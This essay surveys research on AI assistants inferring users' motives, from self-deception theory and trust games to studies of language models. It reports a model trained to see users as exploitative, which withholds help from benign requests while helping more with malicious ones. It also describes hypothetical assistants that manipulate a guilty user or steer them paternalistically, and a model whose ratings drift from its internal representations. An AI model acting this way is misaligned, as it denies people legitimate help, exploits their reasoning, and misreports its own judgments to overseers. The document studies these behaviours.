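# AI assistants that attribute hidden motives to people: when it improves accuracy and when it does harm

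## What is a cynical model of a user?

Most requests to AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, leave something out. A person who wants help with a resignation letter may intend to leave the job or may want to use the letter to get a raise, and the better reply depends on which. An assistant therefore has to guess at the person's purpose, and it can guess generously or suspiciously. It guesses cynically when it attributes the request to something less flattering than the reason the person gives, such as self-interest, a wish for status, or a comfortable belief held against the evidence.

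Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the general ability to infer what another person believes, wants and intends. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can predict behaviour by attributing such states to others.

A user model is what an assistant represents about the person it is talking to. *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) defined it as a store of explicit assumptions about the user that may matter for how a system conducts a dialogue. Holding data about someone is not enough. If a Mr Jones asks a company database for his bonus and it returns "40", the program has looked up a fact about him without modelling him. Wahlster also wanted the program to be able to retract its assumptions.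 A student who says that San Francisco is the capital of California presumably believes it. After correcting the student, a tutoring program should delete that belief from the user model, though it remains true that the student said it.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's assistants, holds its assumptions about a user somewhere in its internal computations rather than in written entries, and they often never appear in the reply. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) drew them out by prompting models to list the three most likely accounts of the person behind a message. In one message, the user felt left out because a friend had not invited them to her wedding. Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being hurt and wanting validation, 0.3 to being confused and wanting an explanation,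 and 0.2 to being angry and wanting empathy.

Each of those accounts contains a motive attribution, a judgment about why someone said or did something. A motive differs from an intention. A colleague who points out your mistake in a meeting intends to point it out whether their motive is to fix the report or to look clever, but your opinion of them will depend on which motive you believe they had.

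### Three readings of one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Was I wrong to skip my friend's wedding?" and adds nothing else.

Read literally, this is a question about what people owe their friends. An assistant that reads it this way answers that missing a wedding is fine with early notice and a decent reason, but rude if you accepted the invitation and then didn't tell anyone you weren't coming. That answer is correct but probably not very useful, because the assistant still doesn't know which of these happened.

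A charitable reading is the most reasonable and well-meant interpretation that the evidence allows. Here the question is slight evidence that the user cares about the friend, because someone who didn't would be less likely to ask. On this reading, the user is uneasy, wants an honest view and may want to mend things. The assistant asks what kept them away and whether the friend knew beforehand. It says that staying away without warning would hurt most people, and it might suggest a phone call. A charitable view of the person doesn't require approval of the act, so the assistant can still answer "yes, you were wrong".

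A cynical reading is that the user stayed away for reasons they would rather not name. Perhaps the trip cost too much, or the friend has done well in life and the user did not want to spend a day being compared with them. The question is then a request to be excused, though the user may not realise it. This reading does not settle how the assistant should respond. It could confront the user ("You already know the answer, and you want someone to excuse you") or, acting on the same belief, supply the excuse it thinks the user wants.

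Researchers have found both responses in models, so an assistant's belief about what a user wants does not by itself determine how it treats them. Cheng and colleagues report that "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in models' assumptions about people who ask for advice or judgment on personal matters. They link that assumption to social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, feelings or self-image. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on different sets of invented news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets described the same tasks but differed in the main motive they gave to people who use AI. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users was more likely to assume that a user wanted validation, but it scored lowest of all the models on every measure of sycophancy.

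One case from that experiment resembles the wedding question. A user who had already done a great deal for their husband that year asked whether it would be wrong not to help him bargain down the cost of an engine repair. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and was "seeking emotional balance". The copy trained on stories of helpful users described someone weighing fairness and reciprocity. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users described someone using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage", as retribution for the husband's failures. Each model gave its account a probability of 0.45. The user's words were identical, so the difference came from what each model's training data contained about other people. Across all its accounts of users, the copy trained on exploitative users mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or advantage in 36%, against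 8% or less for the other models.

### Where the cynical picture comes from

A serious body of theory supports the cynical reading. According to this theory, people follow incentives, seek status, and hide both facts from themselves.

The first claim is familiar from economics, where inferring what people want from what they do instead of what they say is called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson set out the method for consumer choice in 1938. If a shopper could afford either of two baskets and takes one, the choice reveals a preference for that one. In the wedding example, the user was free that weekend and had the money for the fare, so they preferred something else to being there. The method shows little more than this ranking. It doesn't identify the motive, because exhaustion, envy and fear of meeting a former partner would all lead to the same absence.

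*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by the writer and software engineer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson, argues that people are "self-interested schemers" who benefit by pretending otherwise. Hanson described the book's method in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Why we have to lie to ourselves*. For each area of life, the book takes the usual explanation of people's behavior, collects facts that make little sense if that explanation is true, and looks for a motive that fits them better. The usual explanation for education is that students go to school to learn. But the last year of high school and the last year of college raise pay about three times as much as other years do, although students learn no more in them. Hanson also used to sit in on classes at Stanford without enrolling or paying, and nobody minded, which is odd if learning is what makes the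 classes valuable. He concludes that students are mostly there to show how smart, conscientious and conformist they are.

Hanson argues that people hide motives such as showing off because human groups rely on norms, many of which concern motives. For example, people can be forgiven for hitting someone by accident but not on purpose. Everyone therefore has reason to keep an acceptable story about their own motives ready. Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who explains decisions without making them. *The Elephant in the Brain* calls self-deception "strategic" for this reason.

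The biological version of the argument is older and comes from the evolutionary theorist Robert Trivers. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, he starts from the puzzle that an animal living alone gains nothing obvious by misrepresenting the world to itself. In a social species, though, deceiving others can be useful, but a conscious deceiver is under stress that shows in the eyes, the voice and sweaty palms. Others who detect the deception may respond with aggression. A deceiver who is unaware of the deception shows none of these signs. Natural selection could therefore favour a mind that keeps true information unconscious and false information conscious, where others will encounter it first.

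Trivers lists several places where this should happen, and two are relevant to the wedding question. In what he calls biased social theory, a husband and wife may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other is hopelessly selfish, but disagree about which is which. In a false narrative of intention, a person covers the real motive with a stream of innocent thoughts, which they can offer as an explanation if anyone asks. Trivers gives himself as an example. He wants to go to a place, C, but cannot justify the trip, so he eagerly takes a chance to visit B, which is nearby, and thinks of C only once he is at B. A wedding guest who "had to" take a work shift that weekend might have done something similar.

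von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add further advantages. Lying knowingly takes mental effort, which the self-deceived are spared. They may face milder punishment if someone finds them out. And people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social benefits of its own.

The support for this is uneven. Trivers cites a survey in which 94% of professors placed themselves in the top half of their profession. Many of them must be wrong, but they could be wrong without unconsciously knowing the truth. He also cites more relevant experiments by Gur and Sackeim, who played recordings of voices to people and measured the skin's electrical response, which rises when people hear their own voice. Some listeners denied that a recording was of them while their skin reacted as if it was. However, the cognitive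 scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that he finds the concept of self-deception misleading, since no part of a person deliberately fools another part, and that overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

Even if psychological evidence supports Simler and Hanson's view of how common hidden motives are, it would be hard to infer from their theory why one person missed a wedding. Hanson says hidden motives matter more than people admit but are never the whole explanation. He compares the motives people usually give to the excuse that the dog ate one's homework, which works only because dogs sometimes do eat homework. His evidence also concerns patterns across schools, hospitals and elections, so it can give an assistant only a starting guess about a stranger. He adds that people pander most in public and may be franker in a bar or with a lover. A late-night question to an assistant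 seems closer to those private settings, which on Hanson's account would be a reason for less suspicion.

### Cynicism and vigilance

*Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) defines cynicism as the attitude that people are primarily motivated by self-interest. In Scientific American's *Can Hopeful Skepticism Replace Harmful Cynicism?*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki described it more harshly, as the belief that people in general are selfish, greedy and dishonest. Both describe a belief about people in general, which someone holds before meeting any particular person. A cynical model of a user, or of anyone else, therefore presumes hidden self-interest, status seeking or self-deception before there is specific evidence of it.

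Motivational vigilance means raising or lowering trust in a statement according to the speaker's intentions and incentives. People do this all the time. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding. By the same logic, advice that goes against the adviser's own interests deserves extra trust. There are formal models of how large such adjustments should be. A vigilant assistant may well form a low opinion of someone's motives, but it is vigilant because different evidence would have led it to a different opinion.

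When a user says they missed a wedding because of illness, a vigilant assistant considers them less candid if they mention spending that weekend at the beach, and more candid if they mention a hospital stay. A cynical assistant can stay suspicious in both cases, because the hospital stay may be an excuse too. The theory of self-deception makes it easy to become cynical in this way, because it predicts that people will sincerely deny their hidden motives. An assistant that relies on the theory too heavily will not count any denial as evidence against a hidden motive.

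Kumar and colleagues produced something close to this fixed presumption. They gave their models requests written with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent. The copy trained on stories of exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests, and no other model did so for more than 2%. They then put five earlier requests from the same user before each new one, and these implied either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. The other trained copies attributed bad intent to ambiguous requests 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. For the copy trained on exploitative users, the difference was zero.

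A charitable presumption can also persist despite contrary evidence. In a game where players could send money to a partner who might return some of it, the copy trained on helpful users still sent an average of $4.30 out of $10 to a partner whose last ten exchanges had been exploitative. Kumar and colleagues note that a transfer alone does not prove misplaced trust, but they do not treat the more generous model as better calibrated.

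### Whose motives, and which harms

An assistant may also have to judge the motives of people other than the user. Suppose the person who skipped the wedding pastes in an article arguing that nobody owes anyone their attendance, and its author sells a course on saying no. The author is a source, and the assistant has to decide how far the incentive to sell should reduce its trust in the argument. Suppose the user then adds that the friend "only invited me for the gift". The friend is an absent person, whom the assistant knows only through the user's account. A user can object to a bad guess, and an assistant can check a source's claims against other sources, but an absent friend has neither protection. Assistants can also err by being too charitable. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), five models judged a physician who had reported a colleague,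 and they credited him with more duty and goodwill, and less self-interest and rivalry, than human judges did.

Attributing a motive to someone can lead to three kinds of harm. One is uncharitable treatment, which means treating the person according to a worse reading than the evidence supports. An assistant can do this without voicing its suspicion, by giving a curt or reduced answer. In *Social Priors*, the suspicious copy of the model gave less help with benign requests than the original did, 0.79 against 0.87 on the researchers' scale. It also gave more help with malicious requests, 0.27 against 0.03, so it was not more careful.

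Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Wahlster gave an example in 1988, though he used it to make a technical point. A system acting as a travel agent wants to sell trips to two well-known resorts. When a customer asks for the cheapest trips, it names those two first, then hurries through eight places it assumes the customer has never heard of. The customer remembers the two resorts, and if they later complain, the system can truthfully say it mentioned the others. The trick depends on a correct user model. With the wedding question, an assistant that has correctly spotted the user's guilt could use it to keep them talking or to push them into an apology they have not thought through.

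Paternalism means overriding or steering a competent person's choice for their supposed good, and it can rest on an entirely sympathetic view of that person. An assistant might decide that the user is lonely and withdrawing from friends, then withhold a straight answer about the wedding and keep turning the conversation towards counselling, which the user never asked about. Even if the assistant were right about the loneliness, it would still not have answered the user's question.

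## Are cynical people better judges of others?

Suspicious people don't seem to be any better than trusting people at telling who is lying. When researchers compare what people expect of others with what those others then do, the expectations are usually too low. Many people still believe that suspicious people see others more accurately, which would be a reason to want a suspicious assistant. Some good experiments seem to support this belief, because they show people hiding selfish choices even from themselves.

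### What the cynic gets right

Economists often measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give some away. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber tested whether they do so because they care about the stranger. Deciders could take $6 and give the stranger $1, or split the money evenly at $5 each. When they could see all the payoffs, 74% chose the even split.

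In another version, the deciders saw only their own payoffs. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5. Deciders could click a button to find out which, at no cost, but 44% didn't. When the $6 option did leave the stranger with $1, only 38% of deciders chose the even split. The groups were small, with 19 deciders in the first version and 32 in the second. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design that ruled out some other explanations.

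A wedding guest who never asks whether their absence would upset the friend may be doing the same thing. Still, the experiment is better evidence about situations than about character. The deciders in both versions came from the same pool, and most of them were fair when they could see the stranger's loss. Knowing whether someone can easily avoid learning whom they hurt therefore helps predict what they will do.

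Good evidence also supports Trivers's idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a demanding cognitive test, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before any persuading began, the researchers privately asked everyone how well they thought they had done. People who expected to persuade someone were 50% more overconfident than the control group and responded less to objective feedback.

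These people were probably not just boasting, because they could expect to win the most money by answering honestly. In the version published in 2019, Schwardmann and van der Weele report that they asked each participant to name the probability at which they would be equally happy with a lottery ticket for a prize or with winning the same prize if they had scored in the top two of their group. Suppose someone privately thinks their chance of being in the top two is 50% but says 80%. If the researchers then draw a ticket with a 70% chance of winning, this person has to take the bet on their own score, even though they think the ticket is more likely to win.

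The feedback contained some random error, so some people became more confident by luck, and they were then more persuasive face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), a team that included Trivers's co-author von Hippel, found the same pattern in a separate experiment. Their participants also favoured sources likely to flatter them when they looked for information about their own performance.

This is much stronger evidence than the survey in which nearly all professors rated themselves above average. But the control group, which had nobody to persuade, was overconfident too, so the wish to persuade explains only part of people's overconfidence. The experiments also measured beliefs about a test score, not how often people are wrong about why they skipped a wedding or took a job.

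The third part of the cynic's case is the desire for status. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others, as distinct from power or money. The review concludes that the desire for it is fundamental. People's self-esteem and health appear to depend on the status others give them, and people prefer settings that offer them more of it and react strongly to losing it. These patterns hold across cultures, ages and personalities, and the desire for status doesn't seem to be a by-product of wanting to belong.

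A motive can be universal without being the main reason for a particular act. A surgeon may want both her colleagues' admiration and her patient's recovery, and may operate just as carefully for either reason. A cynic who guesses that she wants admiration is probably right, but is wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about the patient.

### How much self-interest people expect

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued that people overestimate how strongly self-interest drives others. They compared people's own attitudes and intentions with what people guessed about others. For example, payment made less difference to whether people said they would give blood, and smoking made less difference to their views on smoking policy, than others expected. Brick and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, registered their plans and then repeated these two studies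 with samples of 800 Americans and 799 Britons. Both results held up.

The researchers measured only what people said they would do, so a cynic can reply that people claim they would give blood for nothing because it sounds good. The same objection applies to a 1999 paper by Chip Heath, who studies organisations. Heath found that people think others care more than they themselves do about pay and job security, and less about learning new things. They may be too cynical about others, or they may be flattering themselves.

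Miller proposed in 1999 that self-interest is a norm as well as a motive, so people feel they need a selfish reason for what they do and give one when asked. Someone who volunteers at a shelter out of sympathy may say that they do it to get out of the house. If Miller is right, stated reasons can hide kindness as well as selfishness, and a judge who always assumes a more selfish motive than the stated one will sometimes be less accurate than one who takes people at their word.

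People may even misjudge their own self-interest in this way. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) found in four studies that people choosing between procedures, such as ways of settling a dispute, picked the one they thought would bring the best material result, but afterwards judged it by how well they had been treated.

In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, Kruger and Gilovich (1999) asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad joint outcomes, and to guess how others would divide it. People overestimated how self-serving others would be. According to *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, a popular account of the study, the spouses' own answers were about even, with each accepting blame for some of the bad events as well as claiming credit for some of the good ones.

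### Trust games

People may flatter themselves in self-reports, and the best way to address this is to watch them make decisions with real money. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes a version of the trust game in which person A has $10 and can keep it or send it to an anonymous person B. If A sends it, the experimenter turns it into $40, which B can split evenly or keep. A purely selfish B would keep all $40, so an A who expects B to be selfish would send nothing.

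On average, about 75% of people in B's position split the money, but participants' estimates were some 20 to 30 percentage points too low. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report this gap for the United States and Europe, for students and non-students, and even for children of eight to ten. They also played the game in 51 seminars with senior managers of an international bank, and in every seminar the managers as a group underestimated each other's trustworthiness by at least 15%. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, found the same tendency when they paid people to be accurate, so careless guessing doesn't explain it.

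This mistake can be expensive. A gets $20 back from a trustworthy B and nothing from an untrustworthy one, so sending the $10 is better on average than keeping it whenever more than half of the Bs are trustworthy. If 75% are trustworthy, sending it returns $15 on average, so an A who keeps the $10 because they think the share is 45% gives up an expected $5. Whether A should trust B also depends on the payoffs. If the experimenter only doubled the money, A could get back no more than the original $10 and so could never gain by sending it.

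People's behaviour in these games is often less cynical than their beliefs. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people trust partly to follow a social norm, not just because they expect to gain.

It is harder to say how far the 75% applies outside the laboratory. The sums are small, and B knows exactly what A loses if B keeps the money. Kuang and colleagues' results suggest that more people would keep it if they could avoid knowing. But B is also anonymous and will never meet A again, which removes many of the usual reasons to behave well. The figure is best taken as evidence against the view that people behave decently only when someone is watching.

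### Why cynicism survives its mistakes

If people are so wrong about each other, one might expect experience to correct them. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's explanation is that experience corrects only one of the two possible mistakes. In the trust game with $10 at stake, there are four possible outcomes:

| | B would split the money | B would keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends it** | A gains $10 and learns that B was honest | A loses $10 and learns that B was not |
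| **A keeps it** | A misses out on $10 and never finds out | A avoids a $10 loss and never finds out |

People who trust too much keep losing money, notice, and become more careful. People who trust too little don't get this feedback, because when they refuse to trust someone, they can't see whether the refusal cost them $10 or saved them $10.

A person who never trusts anybody gets no evidence, so their view doesn't change. Someone who trusts occasionally does see some honest behaviour, but may still not learn from it. Suppose Anna meets 100 strangers, of whom 75 would split the money. She trusts 40 and picks no better than chance, so 30 repay her and 10 don't. She could conclude that about three quarters of people are honest. But she may think she chose those 40 well, and assume the other 60 would have cheated her, since that was why she refused them. She then counts 30 honest people out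 of 100, which seems to confirm her low opinion of strangers.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the role of feedback. Participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided whether to trust each of them in the game. One group got no feedback on how the people in the videos had behaved. A second group learned whether a person was trustworthy only if they had sent that person money, as in ordinary life. A third group learned it every time. All three groups began by underestimating how many people were trustworthy. By the end, the third group no longer did, but the other two still did, even though the feedback the second group received was accurate.

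Outside the laboratory, distrust can also change how other people behave. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite a study by Stavrova and others that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. Cynical people later reported more disrespectful treatment, and people who had been treated disrespectfully became more cynical. A cynic may therefore have real evidence of bad behaviour without realising they helped cause it.

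Even so, distrust is sometimes the safer choice. If misplaced trust loses an amount L and well-placed trust gains an amount G, trusting pays on average when the chance that the other person is honest exceeds L / (L + G). In the game above, L and G are both $10, so the threshold is 50%. If the possible loss were nine times the possible gain, the threshold would be 90%, and a person who correctly believed that 75% of strangers are honest should still refuse. A large possible loss is a reason to be cautious, but not a reason to believe that fewer strangers are honest.

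### Are cynics clever?

People tend to think that cynics are clever. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, described a cynical person and an idealistic person to 195 Americans and asked which of the two should do various tasks. On average, participants gave the cynic 70% of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a math problem, but only 6% of the social ones, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Even participants who weren't cynical did this. The cynic's share of the intellectual tasks fell to 56% when the researchers dropped the social tasks and replaced the word "idealistic" with "positive". It was 62% among 137 German students.

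More cynical people tended to score lower on tests of ability and skill. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism had a correlation of −0.25 with a combined measure of reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills. In another German sample, of 879 young people, higher cognitive ability at 16 to 18 predicted lower cynicism one to seven years later (−0.17). In Stavrova and Ehlebracht's analysis of a survey of 192,115 people in 30 countries, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy.

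These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people in cynicism, so many cynics are very clever. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Able people may live in safer places and meet fewer cheats, or cynics may learn less because they distrust what others could teach them.

In countries with strong rule of law and little corruption, able people were much less cynical than less able people. The correlation between cynicism and literacy was −0.29 in Denmark but only −0.07 in Russia, which had the worst score for corruption and rule of law. Singapore was an exception, with a correlation near zero even though it was one of the least corrupt countries in the survey. Able people's cynicism depended heavily on the country they lived in, while people with the lowest scores were about equally cynical everywhere. Stavrova and Ehlebracht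 suggest that blanket suspicion may be a sensible default for people who can't tell when suspicion is needed.

None of this directly measures how well cynics judge other people. Numeracy is a different skill, and Stavrova and Ehlebracht cite research in which intelligence did not predict well who could tell trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones. Lie detection is a better test of that ability.

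### Can suspicious people spot liars?

Few people are good at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 people who lied or told the truth. The judges, who had no training or equipment and didn't know the speakers, were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

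This is a weaker argument for suspicion than it looks, because the experiments typically use equal numbers of lies and truths, as *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) emphasises in its reanalysis of the same data. If only 10 statements in 100 were lies, a judge with the average hit rates would catch about 5 of them but also reject about 35 of the 90 truths, so roughly seven in eight accusations would be false. This judge would be right about 60 times in 100, while someone who believed every statement would be right 90 times.

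Making people more suspicious doesn't make their judgments much more accurate either. In experiments, they generally catch more lies but also disbelieve more true statements, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

*Not Pollyannas*, a 2010 paper by Carter and Weber, reported evidence that trusting people are better at detecting lies. But in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) found that general trust predicted neither accuracy nor the tendency to believe people. FORRT's database of replications lists their study as a failed replication. There is therefore no good evidence that either trusting or cynical people are better at detecting lies.

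Trusting people don't seem to be especially gullible about facts, either. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, ran three studies with 679 people in total. In the first, participants judged 37 claims that most people can't check from memory, such as whether alcohol lowers core body temperature. Trusting people did not accept more statements as true in any of the three studies. Markowitz (2024), in *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated*, found that people who think they are good at catching lies are no better at it.

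People are bad at detecting lies, either because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these explanations in four meta-analyses and found more support for the second, that liars and honest people don't behave very differently. If so, a cleverer or more suspicious observer has little to work with, and would do better to look for evidence outside the conversation.

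### What this means for a machine judge

AI systems have just as few signs to go on. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether people were telling the truth, and its best result was 57.7%. In one setting, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, it caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of each, that is about 53% accuracy, no better than the human average. The models in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* had the opposite bias, judging 67% to 99% of messages to be true. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a model can catch most lies by calling almost everyone a liar, so a high catch rate is evidence of insight only if false accusations are also rare.

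The human studies support starting with a fairly good opinion of strangers and adjusting it to the setting. An assistant that screens emails from unknown senders promising large inheritances should expect mostly fraud, but one that answers questions about weddings should not. When a mistake could do serious harm, an assistant can be careful about what it provides without deciding that this particular user is dishonest, just as a person can decline a risky trade with someone who is probably honest.

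One-sided feedback could be a worse problem for assistants than for people. If an assistant refuses a harmless request because it suspects the user, the user may just leave, and nothing in the conversation shows that the suspicion was wrong. A developer who learned only from granted requests would be like the participants who got feedback only on the people they had trusted. Also checking a random sample of refusals would bring the developer closer to the group whose bias disappeared.

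Motives are even harder to judge, because even complete feedback wouldn't reveal them. In the trust game, everyone can eventually see whether B split the money, but nobody sees why. The wiggle-room experiment has the same limit. When the payoffs were visible, 26% of deciders took the $6. When deciders could avoid knowing the stranger's payoff, 62% of those for whom taking the $6 would hurt the stranger took it. The difference is good evidence that some people use ignorance as cover. But if we know only that one decider didn't press the button and took the $6, we can't tell whether he would have shared the money or still taken the $6 had he known.

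## Do language models read people's motives cynically?

Language models mostly don't read people's motives cynically. In the most detailed experiments so far, models judged a man's motives for reporting his colleague more kindly than people did, and one model almost never suggested spite until the story gave a reason for it. The exceptions tend to come from the setting, the wording of the question or the training data. One example is the copy of Qwen that Kumar and colleagues trained on stories about exploitative users.

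### A physician reports his colleague

Researchers can't look up a person's true motive, so they compare models' guesses with people's. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story that psychologists had already given to two groups of 125 and 742 people. In the story, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never happened. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

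Each participant read one of the four endings and rated 28 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Sixteen were about Bauer's character. The other twelve were about what he wanted, covering duty ("do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage") and hostility ("make others look bad"). Five models then answered the same questions as simulated participants, each with an assigned age, gender and student status.

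The models broadly agreed with people about Bauer's character. They rated it higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and generally highest when he went to the compliance office or the authorities. But they rated his motives more favorably than people did. Averaged over all the endings, the models rated his concern for others 1.13 points higher, his sense of duty 0.70 points higher, his hostility 1.07 points lower, and his self-interest 0.91 points lower.

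The gap was largest when Bauer went to the newspaper. These are the average ratings from the smaller human group and from the models that read the same version:

| | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| **GPT-4o** | 5.78 | 4.79 | 2.12 | 1.76 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 5.90 | 5.12 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5.61 | 4.79 | 2.16 | 1.32 |
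| **gpt-oss-120b** | 5.51 | 5.16 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 4.89 | 3.04 | 2.32 | 2.63 |

People found it easier to believe that Bauer wanted to hurt someone than that he wanted to help someone. Every model showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was small for Llama, the smallest of the five.

Reporting the fraud also raised every model's rating of Bauer's concern for others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points compared with keeping quiet. It made no difference to people's ratings of his concern, although it greatly raised their ratings of his sense of duty. They may have thought he was doing what he ought to do without having anyone in particular in mind.

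When Bauer kept quiet, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated his self-interest at 4.78 and gpt-oss-120b rated it at 4.64, while people in the smaller group rated it at 3.80. Both models also rated his sense of duty lower than people did. So a model can judge someone more charitably than people do when that person does the approved thing, but more cynically when they fail to do it.

Newer models show the same tilt. For *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Xiaoyan Wu and Fan Shi gave the same story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points depending on the model and the ending. They rated his hostility lower, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. Their ratings for duty were close to people's unless he went to the newspaper. Wu had a grant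 from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but according to the paper the company had no role in the research.

### What the model represents and what it reports

A model might rate Bauer's hostility low because it doesn't represent Bauer as hostile. It might also represent Bauer as hostile but still give a low rating, perhaps because its training discouraged unkind remarks about people who report fraud. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so Wu and Shi examined the internals of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google.

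Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each read one property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. To train the probes, they wrote descriptions of 70 everyday events, such as someone telling a landlord or a coach about a problem. Each description had four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's reason. The probes learned to tell from Gemma's activations which of the four motives a text stated. None of the events resembled medical fraud, so a probe could not succeed on Bauer's story just by recognising the subject.

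Gemma then read the story and one statement about Bauer's motives. Just before it answered with a number, Wu and Shi recorded the probe's reading and the rating the model was about to give. They put both on a scale where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing motive, such as self-interest when the motive is concern for others. If Gemma were hiding a suspicion, the probe would score high and the rating low.

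When Bauer went to the compliance office, the scores were:

| Motive | Probe | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| **Concern for others** | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| **Self-interest** | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| **Hostility** | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma rated hostility and self-interest close to zero. It also represented them weakly, with probe readings close to zero and within the margin of error of the ratings. For duty and concern for others, Gemma's ratings were far above the probe's readings. Gemma rated Bauer's concern for others almost as high as that of people whose texts said outright that they wanted to help, but the probe's reading for Bauer was hardly higher than for texts about people acting for themselves.

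The extra virtue in Gemma's ratings therefore seems to enter between the representation and the answer. In another test that supports this, Wu and Shi added a sentence stating that Bauer acted from professional duty, and the probe's reading rose from 0.42–0.69, depending on the ending, to 0.84–0.92. Gemma's activations thus distinguished a stated duty from one that a reader has to infer, but its ratings barely changed because they were already above 1 without the sentence.

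The cause is unknown. One obvious possible cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, since it rewards answers that people like. Wu and Shi also tested a version of Gemma that hadn't had that training, but its ratings varied too little for a useful comparison.

A low reading means little if the probe can't detect the motive, so Wu and Shi tested this. An explicit statement that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt raised the hostility probe's reading to between 0.90 and 1.01. A hint of a grudge raised the reading by 0.24 and Gemma's rating by 0.20. But a sentence making the two doctors rivals for a position raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50 and the self-interest probe's reading by only 0.03. That probe may miss self-interest that is only implied, so the evidence that Gemma has no unreported suspicion of self-interest is weaker than the evidence about hostility.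 Even for hostility, the probe's readings were slightly above the ratings, so a little suspicion may go unreported.

Wu and Shi also tried steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They took the difference between Gemma's average activations for hostile texts and for dutiful ones, and added 88% of it just before the model answered. This raised the hostility rating to the human average and the self-interest rating nearly to it. But it also raised the rating for concern for others, which was already above the human average. The duty rating barely moved until they had applied about 80% of the opposite change, and then it fell steeply. No single adjustment made Gemma's judgments match people's, so a developer couldn't make an assistant more worldly just by making it more suspicious.

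### When the story supplies a grudge

Someone who would never have thought of spite as a motive may still give it a 3 when asked to rate it. Wu and Shi therefore also used an earlier study in which 201 people explained in their own words why an employee, Stephan or Stephanie, had or hadn't reported colleagues for giving insurance customers misleading advice. They gave Gemma the same story and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending.

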